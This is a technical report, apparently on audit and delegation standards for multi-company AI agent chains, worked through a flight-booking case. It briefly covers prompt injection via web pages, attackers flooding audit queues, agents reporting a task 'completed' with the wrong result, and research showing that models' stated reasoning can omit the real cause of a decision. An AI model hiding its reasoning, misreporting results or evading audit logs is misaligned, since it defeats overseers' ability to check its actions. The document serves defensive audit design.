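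One obstacle is the lack of a shared trust anchor, meaning a key that a checker already trusts and can use to verify other keys. The airline may have the agency's key but not the assistant app's. The app's company can publish its key on its website, but Reece points out that tying a key to a real company always needs some initial check. The airline can do this check just once if the company signs each new key with the old one.

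Another obstacle is that usually only the issuer enforces the limits. In the flight case, the agency's own server signed the hop-two token without "refundable". The signature is valid, and the airline cannot tell from the token that a limit is missing. The airline could ask the assistant app's company, but calling for every request would slow bookings and make them fail whenever that company's server was offline. It would also reveal to the company when and where its agent's authority was used. Reece therefore requires that the airline be able to verify the narrowing from the data it receives.

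One simple design would send the earlier tokens along with each new one, which would contain the hash of the token before it. The airline could check the signatures and hashes, then compare the limits. Each token would have to be tied to its holder's key; otherwise, the airline could reuse the copies it received. This design would also reveal to the airline that the traveller was willing to pay 400 euros when the agency had offered only 380.

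*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to record the agents in a chain, some of which disclose only part of the chain. Partial disclosure may suit an agency that wants to keep its suppliers secret, but the airline cannot compare limits that the agency hides and would have to trust the agency about them.

An agent can act on someone else's property even when every token in the chain is valid. Suppose an agent has permission to change bookings, and an attacker gives it another passenger's booking number. Reece requires the airline to check both that the agent may change bookings and that the traveller it represents is entitled to change this one.

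Some hops do not use OAuth. In a message to the IETF's mailing lists, Sweeney (2026), an engineer building a commercial product for delegating credentials, described agents that shop for a consumer across many retail sites. On some of these sites the only login is a session cookie, a string that the site gives a browser after the customer signs in. Neither a cookie nor an API key has a place for a delegation chain, so the shop treats the agent as the customer. Sweeney asked for a format for evidence tied to the content of an action, whether or not the shop uses OAuth.

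The deployer can narrow this gap by keeping the cookie or key in a gateway, a separate program that checks the agent's token before forwarding the request. The OpenID Foundation writes that organisations already have to choose between the risk of spreading API keys and running gateways solely to keep those keys from agents. An outsider would still have to rely on the deployer's record, because the shop received only the cookie.

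A more basic problem arises when the agent can also use the traveller's saved login, because it can then book without presenting a token. Reece concedes that a valid chain then shows only that the presented delegation was valid, not that it governed the action. NIST describes one such setup, running agents on a user's computer under the user's own account, as a common model. A profile should therefore require deployers to remove such access for the actions it covers, though the airline couldn't easily check that they had.

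There is little evidence so far on how well the ten requirements work in practice. Reece reports an implementation of all ten but has not published the details. Reece also filed a patent disclosure with the IETF on July 30, 2026, which relates to the requirements section of an earlier version. Anyone who wants to build a profile on that section should first find out the licence terms.

### Taking authority back

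Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires. It may be needed if the traveller cancels the trip or the agency discovers that someone has stolen a token. But a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token.

The simplest protection is a short token lifetime. If the issuer revokes a one-hour token at minute five and no service checks its status, the token stays usable for another 55 minutes. A five-minute token always expires less than five minutes after it is revoked. Shorter lifetimes create more traffic, because an agent on a one-hour task needs twelve tokens instead of one. The agent also has to stop if it cannot reach the issuer.

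A status list makes longer token lifetimes safer. The issuer gives each token a position in a row of bits, then signs and publishes the row. A 0 at that position means the token is valid, and a 1 means the issuer has revoked it. A list for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. The airline downloads the list periodically and looks up tokens in its own copy, so the issuer doesn't learn which token the airline is checking. If the airline downloads the list every ten minutes, a revoked one-hour token stays usable for at most ten minutes after the issuer updates the list.

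Shared security signals are faster. Under the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for these signals, the issuer notifies services when it ends a session or finds a stolen credential, so a service could stop accepting the token within seconds. However, the service must have arranged beforehand to receive the signals, so this method does not work for most first encounters. A lost signal can also leave the token usable until it expires.

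Reece requires services to be able to refuse a token when their revocation data is older than a set limit. This prevents an attacker from using a stolen token by blocking revocation updates. But a long outage at the agency's issuer could also stop genuine bookings, so an airline might accept older data for a seat reservation than for a payment.

Chains make revocation even harder. Token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, as Jones and colleagues state, so revoking the first token doesn't automatically revoke the others. The expiry rule limits the damage. Without it, if the first agent gets a one-hour token at 10:00 and each later agent trades for a new one-hour token just before the old one expires, authority could last until almost 13:00 over three hops. If the traveller withdrew it at 10:05 and no server checked for revocation, agents could go on using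 it for nearly two hours and 55 minutes. With the rule, every token would expire by 11:00, so agents could use the withdrawn authority for at most 55 minutes.

A refresh token can undo this protection because it lets an agent get new access tokens without going back to the user. Jones and colleagues say that servers will typically not issue one in an exchange, but they allow it when the agent needs access after the original credential is no longer valid. A profile could forbid refresh tokens that last longer than the traveller's grant.

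Revocation also does not undo completed actions. If the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket, revoking its token only prevents further purchases.

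## How agents and tools from different vendors exchange messages

A token reaches the airline inside a message, so the companies also have to agree on a message format. In the flight case, agents exchange messages with other agents and with a tool. The traveller's agent and the agency's agent each send a request to another company's agent, which can interpret it, ask questions and take hours to finish. The airline's agent then calls the reservation system, a tool with a fixed set of operations.

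The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers calls from agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers requests between agents. Both are in wide use. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant with other companies' apps.

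The foundation, an industry body that the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025, now hosts both MCP and A2A. MCP came from Anthropic and was one of the new body's founding projects. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which moved it to the new body on August 17, 2026. A single host makes coordination easier, but neither protocol is an approved ISO or IETF standard. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a profile could refer to them but probably could not make them binding.

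### Calling a tool with MCP

The current MCP specification is dated July 28, 2026. The agent's side of the connection is the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server. The airline's agent can first send `server/discover` to learn which protocol versions and features the server supports. A second request, `tools/list`, returns the tools, each with a schema, which is a formal description of the fields that the tool accepts. The agent then makes the call:

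```text
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.airline.example
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Name: issue_ticket
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_ticket",
    "arguments": {"fare": "F-2207", "cabin": "economy"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
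      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        {"name": "airline-agent", "version": "3.1"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "traceparent":
        "00-8a3c60f7d169f8d21e9c4b7f05a2d613-e02d6c18f35b4a19-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The headers repeat the method and the tool's name, so a gateway can block a forbidden tool without reading the body. The specification recommends the "clientInfo" field but does not require it. The field contains only the client's own description of itself, so it cannot replace a credential.

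Each result has a type. "Complete" marks an ordinary result, and "input_required" means the server needs more information, perhaps from a person, before it can finish. A tool may also have a schema for its output. The reservation system can then commit to returning a true-or-false field, "refundable", which a few lines of ordinary code can compare with the limit in the token. Without a schema, the result might be a sentence such as "Your Flex Light ticket is ready", which a language model has to interpret. A profile should require output schemas at least for tools that spend money.

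MCP reports protocol errors with numeric codes. For example, if the server does not support the requested version, it returns error -32022 and a list of the versions it does support, and the client can retry with one of those. When the failure is inside the tool, such as a sold-out flight, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag. An auditor who searched the logs only for error codes would miss these failures.

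The July version removed the exchange of greetings that older clients use to open a connection. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a client and a server cannot work together if one supports only the older versions and the other only the new one. The official client for the TypeScript programming language still uses the old greeting unless a developer changes a setting, as Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains. A profile therefore has to name the versions it accepts, and for now it should probably accept both old and new ones.

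The new version also makes logs harder to read. Previously, a server could give a series of calls a session number, and anyone reading its log could group the calls by that number. The new version removes these sessions, according to the change list of the Model Context Protocol (2026), so the log no longer groups requests this way. If the connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to resend the request under a new request number. One ticket order can then appear twice in the log under unrelated request numbers, and an investigator could mistake the retry for a second purchase.

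### Handing a task to another agent with A2A

In A2A, the traveller's agent starts by finding the agency's agent card at a fixed location on the agency's website. The card can list several addresses for messages, each with its own protocol version. The traveller's agent picks an address and calls the `SendMessage` operation.

A message consists of parts, which can contain text, a file, a link or structured data. The traveller's limits belong in a data part. If they arrive as text, the agency's language model has to extract them, and it may leave one out. A2A does not specify the field names inside a data part, so a profile for bookings would have to define them.

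The agency's agent can answer at once or open a task, which has its own identifier and moves through a set of states:

| State | What it would mean for the flight |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The agency's agent has received the request |
| Working | It is comparing fares |
| Input required | It needs an answer, such as a choice between two flights |
| Auth required | It needs further proof of permission |
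| Completed | It has delivered a ticket |
| Failed | An error ended the work |
| Canceled | The traveller's agent called the task off |
| Rejected | The agency's agent declined the task |

Version 1.0 has a ninth value for an unspecified state. The last four states in the table are final, so if the traveller wants another date after the ticket arrives, the agents open a new task. A shared context identifier links it to the old one. The traveller's agent can ask for the current state, keep a connection open for updates, or give the agency an address for notifications.

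A completed task can still have the wrong result. The agency's agent decides when to report completion, and it would do so even if it had bought a non-refundable business-class ticket instead of the right one. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* describes cancellation as the end of updates for a task, so canceling doesn't return a ticket that the airline has already issued. An audit therefore needs both the task's final state and the ticket itself, which A2A delivers as an "artifact".

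A2A also defines a set of named errors. A client states its A2A version in a header on every request, and the server returns `VersionNotSupportedError` if it does not support that version. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a missing header means version 0.3, not the latest version. A client built for version 1.0 that omits the header can therefore get an error from a server that supports only 1.0.

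### The IETF's work on agent communication

On July 23, 2026, the IETF held a session in Vienna on whether to set up a working group called Agent Communication Protocols, or agentproto. Engineers from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba argued for it. They proposed a session layer beneath MCP and A2A that would maintain a long interaction across companies, through interruptions, and in a mix of text, audio and video. They also wanted a framework document to explain how this layer fits with existing work on identity and authorisation. In one of their examples, a user planning a business trip says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the right company, possibly several hops away, without affecting the flight booking.

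The draft minutes from the IETF (2026) record considerable disagreement. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that MCP was about to remove its sessions, which it did five days later. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind MCP and A2A would rebuild their protocols on a new layer when both already handled context at scale. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework and waiting until someone had shown that agents could pass complicated authorisation data safely.

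Ted Hardie thought the real problem was passing context across trust boundaries, and wanted the charter rewritten around that. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of building blocks that would work, and suggested that an identifier with simple rules for passing it on might be worth standardising. His proposal is the closest to what an audit profile needs. Naveed Ihsanullah raised a problem that an identifier would not solve. Sessions end and credentials expire, so an auditor also needs a lasting record of who was responsible for the agent.

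In a non-binding show of hands, 154 people favoured forming a group with the proposed charter and 51 opposed it, but only 38 thought the initial scope was correct and 124 did not. While 137 people were willing to write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the protocols. This is a weak basis for a profile because a profile depends on what vendors build.

The session ended with plans for a new mailing list and more work on the charter. There is no confirmation that the IETF has since chartered the group. The "atp" session planned for IETF 127 on November 18, 2026, is a different effort. It concerns Authenticated Transfer, the protocol behind the social network Bluesky, and its meeting page shows no link to agentproto.

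### One identifier across three companies

A2A's context identifier can group tasks, but MCP has no standard field for it, so it may get lost when the airline's agent calls the reservation system. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), works with both protocols. Companies already use it to follow a request through their own software. It puts four fields into one header:

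```text
traceparent: 00-8a3c60f7d169f8d21e9c4b7f05a2d613-5c1e07a94bd2f836-01
```

| Field | Value here | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the header format |
| Trace identifier, 32 digits | `8a3c…d613` | Stays the same for the whole chain of requests |
| Parent identifier, 16 digits | `5c1e…f836` | Identifies the caller's step that sent this request, so it changes at every hop |
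| Flags | `01` | Shows that the caller may have recorded this trace |

The digits are hexadecimal (0 to 9 and a to f). In A2A over the web, the field is sent as an ordinary header. In MCP, it goes in "_meta", as in the ticket call above.

Engineers normally use tracing to find slow or broken software, and often keep only a small sample of traces for that. An audit can't rely on a sample, so a profile should require companies to record consequential actions however the trace flags are set.

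In the flight case, the identifiers would look like this:

| | Traveller's agent to agency | Agency's agent to airline | Airline's agent to reservation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | A2A | A2A | MCP |
| Trace identifier | `8a3c…d613` | `8a3c…d613` | `8a3c…d613` |
| Parent identifier | `5c1e…f836` | `91b4…07ce` | `e02d…4a19` |
| Trace identifier if the agency drops it | `8a3c…d613` | None | `2f90…77be` |

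If the header is intact, an investigator can search all three companies' records for one number and use the parent identifiers to put the requests in order. The investigator can then see which message led to the ticket, even if the agency's agent asked the airline three times before booking.

If the agency drops the header, the airline starts a new trace, so its records and those of the assistant app's company have different trace identifiers. The app's company can show that it sent a request with "refundable", and the airline can show that it received one without it. Only the agency can connect the two, and the agency may be at fault. The booking reference on the ticket would help, as would the traveller's reference in the tokens if each company passed it on. But a refused or abandoned request has no booking reference, and some hops don't use tokens.

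The W3C standard allows a company to drop the header and start a new trace when a request enters its network. Trammell noted at the Vienna session that trace identifiers work in closed environments but not in open ones. A profile would have to forbid the restart or require the company to record the old and new identifiers together. A tester can easily check the rule by sending the agency a request with a known trace identifier and looking for that identifier in what the airline receives.

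### Adding who acted and for whom

The W3C header has no field for the actor, the principal, the delegation chain or the state of the authorisation. It can show that three requests belong together but not that they were all for this traveller. Kühlewind and Birkholz outline two ways to add the missing information. One is a set of new headers, shown here with invented values for the agency's call to the airline:

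```text
Audit-Trace-ID: 8a3c60f7d169f8d21e9c4b7f05a2d613
Audit-Parent-ID: 91b4d7203e6a07ce
Audit-Actor: booking-agent.agency.example
Audit-On-Behalf-Of: traveller-52c8
Audit-Delegation-Chain: traveller-52c8, 7f3a91c2.assistant.example,
  booking-agent.agency.example
Audit-Auth-State: auth-001
```

The other is an "audit" claim inside the access token, and this claim holds the trace identifier, the parent identifier and the delegation chain. All these names are placeholders in the draft, which leaves open how they would relate to the W3C header.

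Headers are easy to add, including on hops that use a cookie or an API key, but any program that forwards the request can change them unless the sender signs them. The issuer's signature protects a claim in a token, but an agent may use one token for many requests, and the parent identifier changes with each request. Putting the trace and parent identifiers in the token would therefore require a new token for every call. A profile could instead put them in a signed header and keep the delegation chain in the token.

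With either method, an agent can copy the trace identifier from someone else's request. An investigator should therefore use the identifier only to find records, and then check the signatures and tokens in them.

### What the shared context gives away

The same identifiers that help an investigator also reveal details of the workflow to every company that receives them. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that a company could tell from a recurring trace identifier that a workflow exists and roughly how large it is. The delegation chain reveals who took part earlier, at least under a pseudonym, and the parent identifiers reveal the workflow's structure. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that people already use such data from tracing systems to profile accounts and scout targets for attack.

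This is a commercial problem for the agency. If it pays a specialist firm to search for fares and that firm's agent appears in the chain, the airline learns who the agency's supplier is and could offer the firm a direct contract. If the airline gets 12 requests under one trace identifier, it can also guess that the traveller is still undecided or that the agency is testing its prices. A hotel and an airline could also use a shared trace identifier to match their logs, despite pairwise names.

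One answer is for a company to replace the chain in outgoing requests with an opaque identifier, which means nothing to outsiders. The agency would send the airline something like `ext-91d0` and keep its own record of the chain. An investigator would give the agency that identifier and ask for the names. The request must still include the limits on price and refunds, because the airline has to check them.

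This protects the supplier, but the investigator must again depend on the middle party. If the agency loses the list or refuses to answer, the investigator is no better off than if the agency had dropped the chain. A profile that allows opaque identifiers should therefore set how long companies must keep the list and how quickly they must respond to a justified request.

Replacing the chain also leaves the trace identifier visible. To hide it, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read the original. Encryption has the advantage that the airline can store the identifier without understanding it, and the auditor can later read it without the agency's help. But someone has to choose the auditor before anything goes wrong, which is hard for a traveller who has never dealt with most of the companies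 involved.

### What must be common and what can stay private

Companies can keep different logging systems if the identifiers in the entries they exchange have a fixed format and length, and if each company records the identifier it received alongside the one it sent. Without a fixed length, one company may shorten an identifier that another expects in full, and a search will miss the match.

Timestamps also need a single format. An example token in the draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz gives its expiry both as 1715674800, a count of seconds since the start of 1970, and as May 14, 2026, at 11:00 UTC. But the number corresponds to a morning in May 2024. The token is only an illustration, but few people would spot the mistake by eye. A written date and time in UTC is safer for records. Clocks also drift, so a ticket can appear to have been issued before it was requested. The parent identifiers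 are then a better guide to the order of events.

To interpret an error or status code, a reader needs to know the protocol and its version. MCP's July version changed the code for a missing resource from -32002 to -32602, which also covers other invalid parameters. A finished A2A task is "completed" in version 0.3 and "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" in version 1.0. A profile should require companies to keep the original code and record which protocol version produced it. It doesn't need to define another set of codes. It should also require companies to keep the schemas of tools and data parts and record their versions. If the agency renames "refundable" to "flexible" in a new version, an auditor needs the old schema to read last month's messages.

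The agency does not have to disclose its prompts, its choice of model, its method of ranking fares or the messages between its internal programs, and none of these has to match what the airline uses. The airline does need to understand the agency's request, and an investigator needs to be able to match that request to the agency's record of sending it.

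## What an agent's audit record has to contain

Most companies that run agents already collect telemetry, which is data about how their software is running, including traces that show how long each step took and which errors occurred. Keeping one trace in a hundred is enough for debugging, but if the booking agency does this, it has probably thrown away the trace of the traveller's ticket.

An audit record has to be complete, meaning that no consequential action is missing, and attributable, meaning that an outsider can tell who acted and who wrote the record. A tester needs an exact definition of "consequential". In a profile for bookings, it could mean any action that spends money, changes a booking, passes on personal data or alters an agent's permissions. Actions outside that definition, such as the 300 fare searches before a purchase, can stay in telemetry.

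Telemetry software often decides what to keep too early for an audit, when a step is just beginning and nobody knows whether the result will be wrong. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools can read, lists fields that can matter for this decision in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*: the operation, the model's provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. The software should supply these fields when the step begins.

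Systems built for auditing can lose records too. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, requires a record of every action that matters for governance. But it also says that recording must not delay the agent, so events wait in a queue that holds 1,024 by default. When the queue is full, the software discards the oldest event. After five failed exports in a row, the software stops exporting for 60 seconds. Even an empty queue would overflow in that time if more than about 17 events arrived per second. An attacker could push the record of a break-in out of the queue by flooding it with harmless events.

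For payments, a profile should reverse this priority and require the agent to store the record before it acts. The delay would usually be short, but bookings would stop if the audit store failed.

### Four types of record

The audit draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, in its version of September 7, 2026, assumes that the auditor does not trust the agent. An agent's records about itself can be useful telemetry, but they cannot prove anything to a third party on their own. Each party therefore records its own part, and the auditor compares the accounts afterwards. The draft proposes four types of record:

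| Type | What it captures | Who writes it | In the flight case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The user's side | The traveller's request |
| Action | A call to a tool or service | The agent or the service | The order for the ticket |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another, with its limits | The agent that passes it on | The traveller's agent gives the agency's agent its limits |
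| Authorization transition | A change in permission, such as a grant, an approval, a narrowing, a revocation or an expiry | No single writer named | The agency lowers the ceiling from 400 to 380 euros |

The assistant app would write the interaction record, because a traveller does not write log entries. The authorisation server is the natural choice to record permission changes because it issues and revokes the tokens.

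The draft is less clear about who writes action records. In one passage the agent generates them, while services write "service records", which are not among the four types. Elsewhere, an action record comes from the boundary where the call took effect, which would make the service its author. A profile should require both sides to write one, so that the agency records what it ordered and the airline records what it received. An investigator could then start from any difference between the two, and could use the airline's record to detect that an agency had kept none.

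All four record types share the trace identifier. Each record also has its own event identifier and a parent identifier, so an investigator can start at the ticket and work back to the traveller's request. In delegation records, no company may remove or reorder the earlier actors.

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that this design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. It also works only after the fact, so it would help the traveller get a refund but would not have stopped the purchase.

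### The wrong ticket as an action record

The airline's reservation system might write this record when it issues the ticket:

```json
{
  "schema": "booking-audit/1",
  "event_id": "c7a2e95d10b84f63",
  "trace_id": "8a3c60f7d169f8d21e9c4b7f05a2d613",
  "parent_id": "e02d6c18f35b4a19",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:06:12Z",
  "type": "action",
  "recorder": "tickets.airline.example",
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "ticket-agent.airline.example"},
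  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "traveller-52c8"},
  "delegation_chain": [
    "traveller-52c8",
    "7f3a91c2.assistant.example",
    "booking-agent.agency.example",
    "ticket-agent.airline.example"
  ],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["book"],
    "limits": {"cabin": "economy", "max_price_eur": 380},
    "expires_at": "2026-12-01T10:10:00Z"
  },
  "action": {
    "type": "tool_call",
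    "target": "tickets.airline.example",
    "operation": "issue_ticket",
    "arguments": {"fare": "F-2207", "cabin": "economy"}
  },
  "decision": "allow",
  "approval": "none",
  "outcome": {
    "status": "success",
    "cabin": "business",
    "refundable": false,
    "price_eur": 372
  }
}
```

The structure follows the draft's example of a calendar entry, whose field names are only placeholders. The schema, recorder, limits, arguments, decision, approval and outcome fields are additions for this case.

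"Actor" identifies which agent acted, and the domain in its identifier points to the company that runs it. "On_behalf_of", "delegation_chain" and "authorization" show whose authority the agent used and the limits on that authority. "Action" records what the agent asked for, and "outcome" records the result. The recorder's name helps an outsider decide how far to trust the record, since the airline has an interest in the dispute. "Approval" covers the person who could have intervened. An explicit "none" means nobody approved the purchase, whereas an empty field could also mean the software failed to fill it in.

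The remaining fields show how this record relates to others. The parent identifier is the value that the airline's agent sent in its trace header. If that agent also uses this value as the event identifier in its own record, the two records can be matched exactly.

The outcome is the most important field in this record because it is the only one that shows the business-class seat. Without it, the record would show only that an agent with permission to book economy requested economy. The calendar example in the draft has no outcome field.

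### Replaying the permissions

Kühlewind and Birkholz treat authorisation as a state that changes over time. The agency's authorisation server could write this record when it exchanges the traveller's token for the one that goes to the airline:

```json
{
  "schema": "booking-audit/1",
  "event_id": "4be1709ac3d85f22",
  "trace_id": "8a3c60f7d169f8d21e9c4b7f05a2d613",
  "parent_id": "5c1e07a94bd2f836",
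  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:04:00Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "recorder": "auth.agency.example",
  "holder": "booking-agent.agency.example",
  "previous_state": {
    "scope": ["search", "book"],
    "cabin": "economy",
    "refundable": true,
    "max_price_eur": 400,
    "expires_at": "2026-12-01T10:15:00Z"
  },
  "new_state": {
    "scope": ["book"],
    "cabin": "economy",
    "max_price_eur": 380,
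    "expires_at": "2026-12-01T10:10:00Z"
  },
  "trigger": {"type": "token_exchange"},
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "booking-agent.agency.example"}
}
```

The two states record what the agent was allowed to do before and after the change. "Trigger" gives the reason for the change, and "actor" names whoever caused it. If a person had approved a higher price, the actor would be that person, which helps establish who could have intervened.

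The "holder" field names the agent whose permission changed. The draft's example lacks this field and names only the user who gave an approval. In a chain of three agents, an auditor would have to guess which one had gained the permission.

To find the permission in force at any time *t*, an investigator takes the records with the same trace identifier, sorts them by time and applies one rule:

```text
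permission(holder, t) = new_state in the holder's latest record up to t,
                        or nothing if there is no record
                        or that state has expired
```

For the agency's agent, the replay gives:

| From | Event | Permission in force |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The traveller's limits arrive | Search and book, economy, refundable, up to 400 euros |
| 10:04 | Token exchange | Book, economy, up to 380 euros |
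| 10:10 | Expiry | None |

Suppose the agency's agent orders the ticket at 10:05. The replay shows that the agent was then allowed to book economy up to 380 euros with no condition about refunds, so the order looks authorised on this evidence alone. The investigator can find the fault only by comparing the two states in the 10:04 record and seeing that "refundable" has disappeared.

The previous state also helps check the log, because it should match the new state in the holder's preceding record. A mismatch means that a record is missing or that someone changed one.

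A replay can also be unfair to a service. If the traveller had withdrawn all authority at 10:05, the records would show no permission at 10:06. But the airline may have last downloaded the list of revoked tokens at 10:00, before the traveller's token was on it. The airline could defend itself by recording the time of its last check, though a profile can leave that field optional.

### Formats in use

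OpenTelemetry's conventions give software common names for telemetry fields. They were still in development in May 2026, according to Greptime (2026), and version 1.37 had already replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry asks existing software to keep following the conventions it already uses unless someone changes a setting. Two companies that both use OpenTelemetry can therefore have different names for the same field.

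The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) does a similar job for security tools. Amazon, Splunk and other companies started it in 2022. Its event for API calls records the caller, the operation and the result, so it suits a security team that wants to see agents' actions next to logins and network traffic. OCSF was not designed around chains of agents.

ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), applies to AI systems in general. It was still at the final-draft stage on June 5, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says the standard covers capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Once published, it would be an approved standard, so a profile could make it binding under the ISO/IEC rules.

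*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording an agent's whole session, including messages, tool calls and reasoning. In a presentation to the IETF, Birkholz and colleagues described today's conversation logs as proprietary and specific to each vendor. Their format has many fields for programming work, such as the files an agent changed, but it treats a change of permission as a free-form event, so two vendors could describe the same approval differently. Another IETF draft pairs the format with vCon, a record of conversations with more detail on the participants and their consent.

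Microsoft's specification focuses on whether a company's rules allowed an action. Every entry must include the decision, which can be to allow, deny, escalate or warn. One component has an optional "outcome" field that defaults to "success". If a program leaves it unset after a failed booking, the record will show that the booking worked.

| Format | Version and status | Fields present | Fields missing or optional |
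|---|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Version 01, September 2026; individual draft | Actor, principal, delegation chain, permissions, trace and parent identifiers | No outcome or recorder in its examples |
| OpenTelemetry, agent conventions | Version 1.41 by May 2026; in development | Operation, provider, agent, model, settings, trace identifier | No delegation chain or permissions; prompts are off by default |
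| OCSF, API events | Published releases since 2023 | Caller, operation, time, result | No dedicated fields for a chain of agents and its limits |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June 2026 | An information model for logged events | The public summary names no individual fields |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Version 01, August 2026; individual draft | Model, messages, tool inputs and results, reasoning | No delegation chain; times of entries are optional |
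| Microsoft | Version 1.0, draft | Time, agent, action, decision | No principal or delegation chain in the entry; approver and trace identifier are optional |

The formats partly complement each other. A company could keep OpenTelemetry for debugging and write a separate audit record for each consequential action, with the same trace identifier in both.

### Full prompts or hashes

The traveller's original words are the only evidence of a mistake made before the first hop, which is a good reason to keep prompts in full. Birkholz and colleagues also require the record to include the full input of each tool call.

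Prompts often contain personal or confidential information, and an audit record may reach more people than the conversation did. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose recording a hash instead, which keeps the prompt's text out of the record but is useless if the company deletes that text.

A profile could require the limits and outcomes in readable form, because other companies have to compare them. For free text, it could require a hash, and the app's company would keep the text itself.

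Hashes of structured data also need a rule for formatting the data, because two programs can write the same request with its fields in a different order and get different hashes. Microsoft avoids this by sorting the field names and removing extra spaces before hashing.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, for example "economy is full, so I will take the next option". This text looks like the best available evidence of why the airline's agent chose business class. Birkholz and colleagues consider such reasoning valuable for auditing decisions, and cite payment-card industry guidance that logs should, where possible, be sufficient to audit the reasoning process. The text can also give an investigator a lead that no other field contains, such as a hidden instruction quoted from a web page.

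But the written reasoning may not be the real cause of the action, as Birkholz and colleagues themselves warn. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models questions with hints about the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are old, and answering test questions is different from buying tickets, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The experiment still shows that a plausible explanation can leave out what caused a decision, and an auditor who has only the text cannot tell when this has happened.

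Some agents also do not expose their reasoning, and some model providers encrypt it, so a deployer may be storing text it cannot read. Birkholz and colleagues allow the readable part of the entry to be empty in that case. If reasoning were mandatory, some vendors' records would have blank fields and others would contain long, private texts.

The agent's reasoning should therefore stay optional in the audit record, and investigators should check it against other records. If the agent wrote that the customer agreed to business class, there should be a matching approval record.

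### Model version and settings

Recording the model's version can help a vendor find a fault that affects many people. If 40 travellers get the wrong ticket, the app company can check whether the same version handled all their requests. Birkholz and colleagues make the model's identifier and provider mandatory, and OpenTelemetry recommends recording settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies.

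These fields cannot prove what happened in a particular case. OpenTelemetry notes that repeating a request with the same seed (a number that steers random choices) makes the same result more likely but does not guarantee it. It also warns that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one, for example when a request passes through an intermediary.

An airline doesn't need the model version or settings to process a booking, so the model version can stay in the records that the deployer already has to keep. The deployer should record the version that answered, because the model name in a request can be less specific. Recording the settings can stay optional.

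### Actions that were refused

A refused action has no effect on the outside world. Recording refusals takes storage and can give an attacker an easy way to fill the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz include users' refusals in interaction records, but they define action records by where an action took effect, so it is unclear where a service's refusal belongs.

For an investigator, though, refusals can be the earliest sign of trouble. A log that records only successes would show the same single entry for an agent that tried 50 customers' booking numbers and got into one of them as for an agent that made one valid request. In the flight case, a logged refusal by the airline would also show the traveller why no ticket arrived and that the agency had dropped a limit.

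A profile should require a record of every refused consequential action. To limit the size of the log, it could let a service combine identical refusals into one entry with a count and the times of the first and last.

### The mandatory fields

The profile needs the following fields. The first five rows apply to every record, and the others depend on its type.

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Schema version | An auditor can interpret the other fields after names or codes change |
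| Record type and event identifier | Other records can refer to exactly this one |
| Trace and parent identifiers | An investigator can join records from different companies and put them in order |
| Time in UTC | An auditor can check whether the permission was still valid |
| Recorder | An outsider knows whose account this is |
| Actor, with its type | An outsider can tell which agent or person acted |
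| Principal and delegation chain, or an opaque reference to them | An investigator can trace the authority back to its source |
| Permission and limits at the time | An auditor can compare what the agent did with what it was allowed to do |
| Operation, target and arguments, with free text as a hash | The agent's request can be checked against the service's account |
| Decision | Refusals and escalations are visible |
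| Outcome | A wrong result is visible even when the request was correct |
| Approval reference, or "none" | An outsider can tell whether a person approved the action |
| For delegations: giver, receiver and limits | An auditor can see where a limit disappeared |
| For permission changes: holder, both states, trigger and responsible actor | An auditor can replay the permissions of each agent |
| For interactions: hash of the text, and the limits the person approved | An investigator can detect a mistake made before the first hop |

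## How audit records are kept so that outsiders can trust them

A record can contain every mandatory field and still be false. If the booking agency keeps the only record of its order to the airline, it can add the missing word "refundable" a week later, when the complaint arrives. An outsider therefore needs to know who wrote a record and whether anyone would notice a later change.

### Who should write the record

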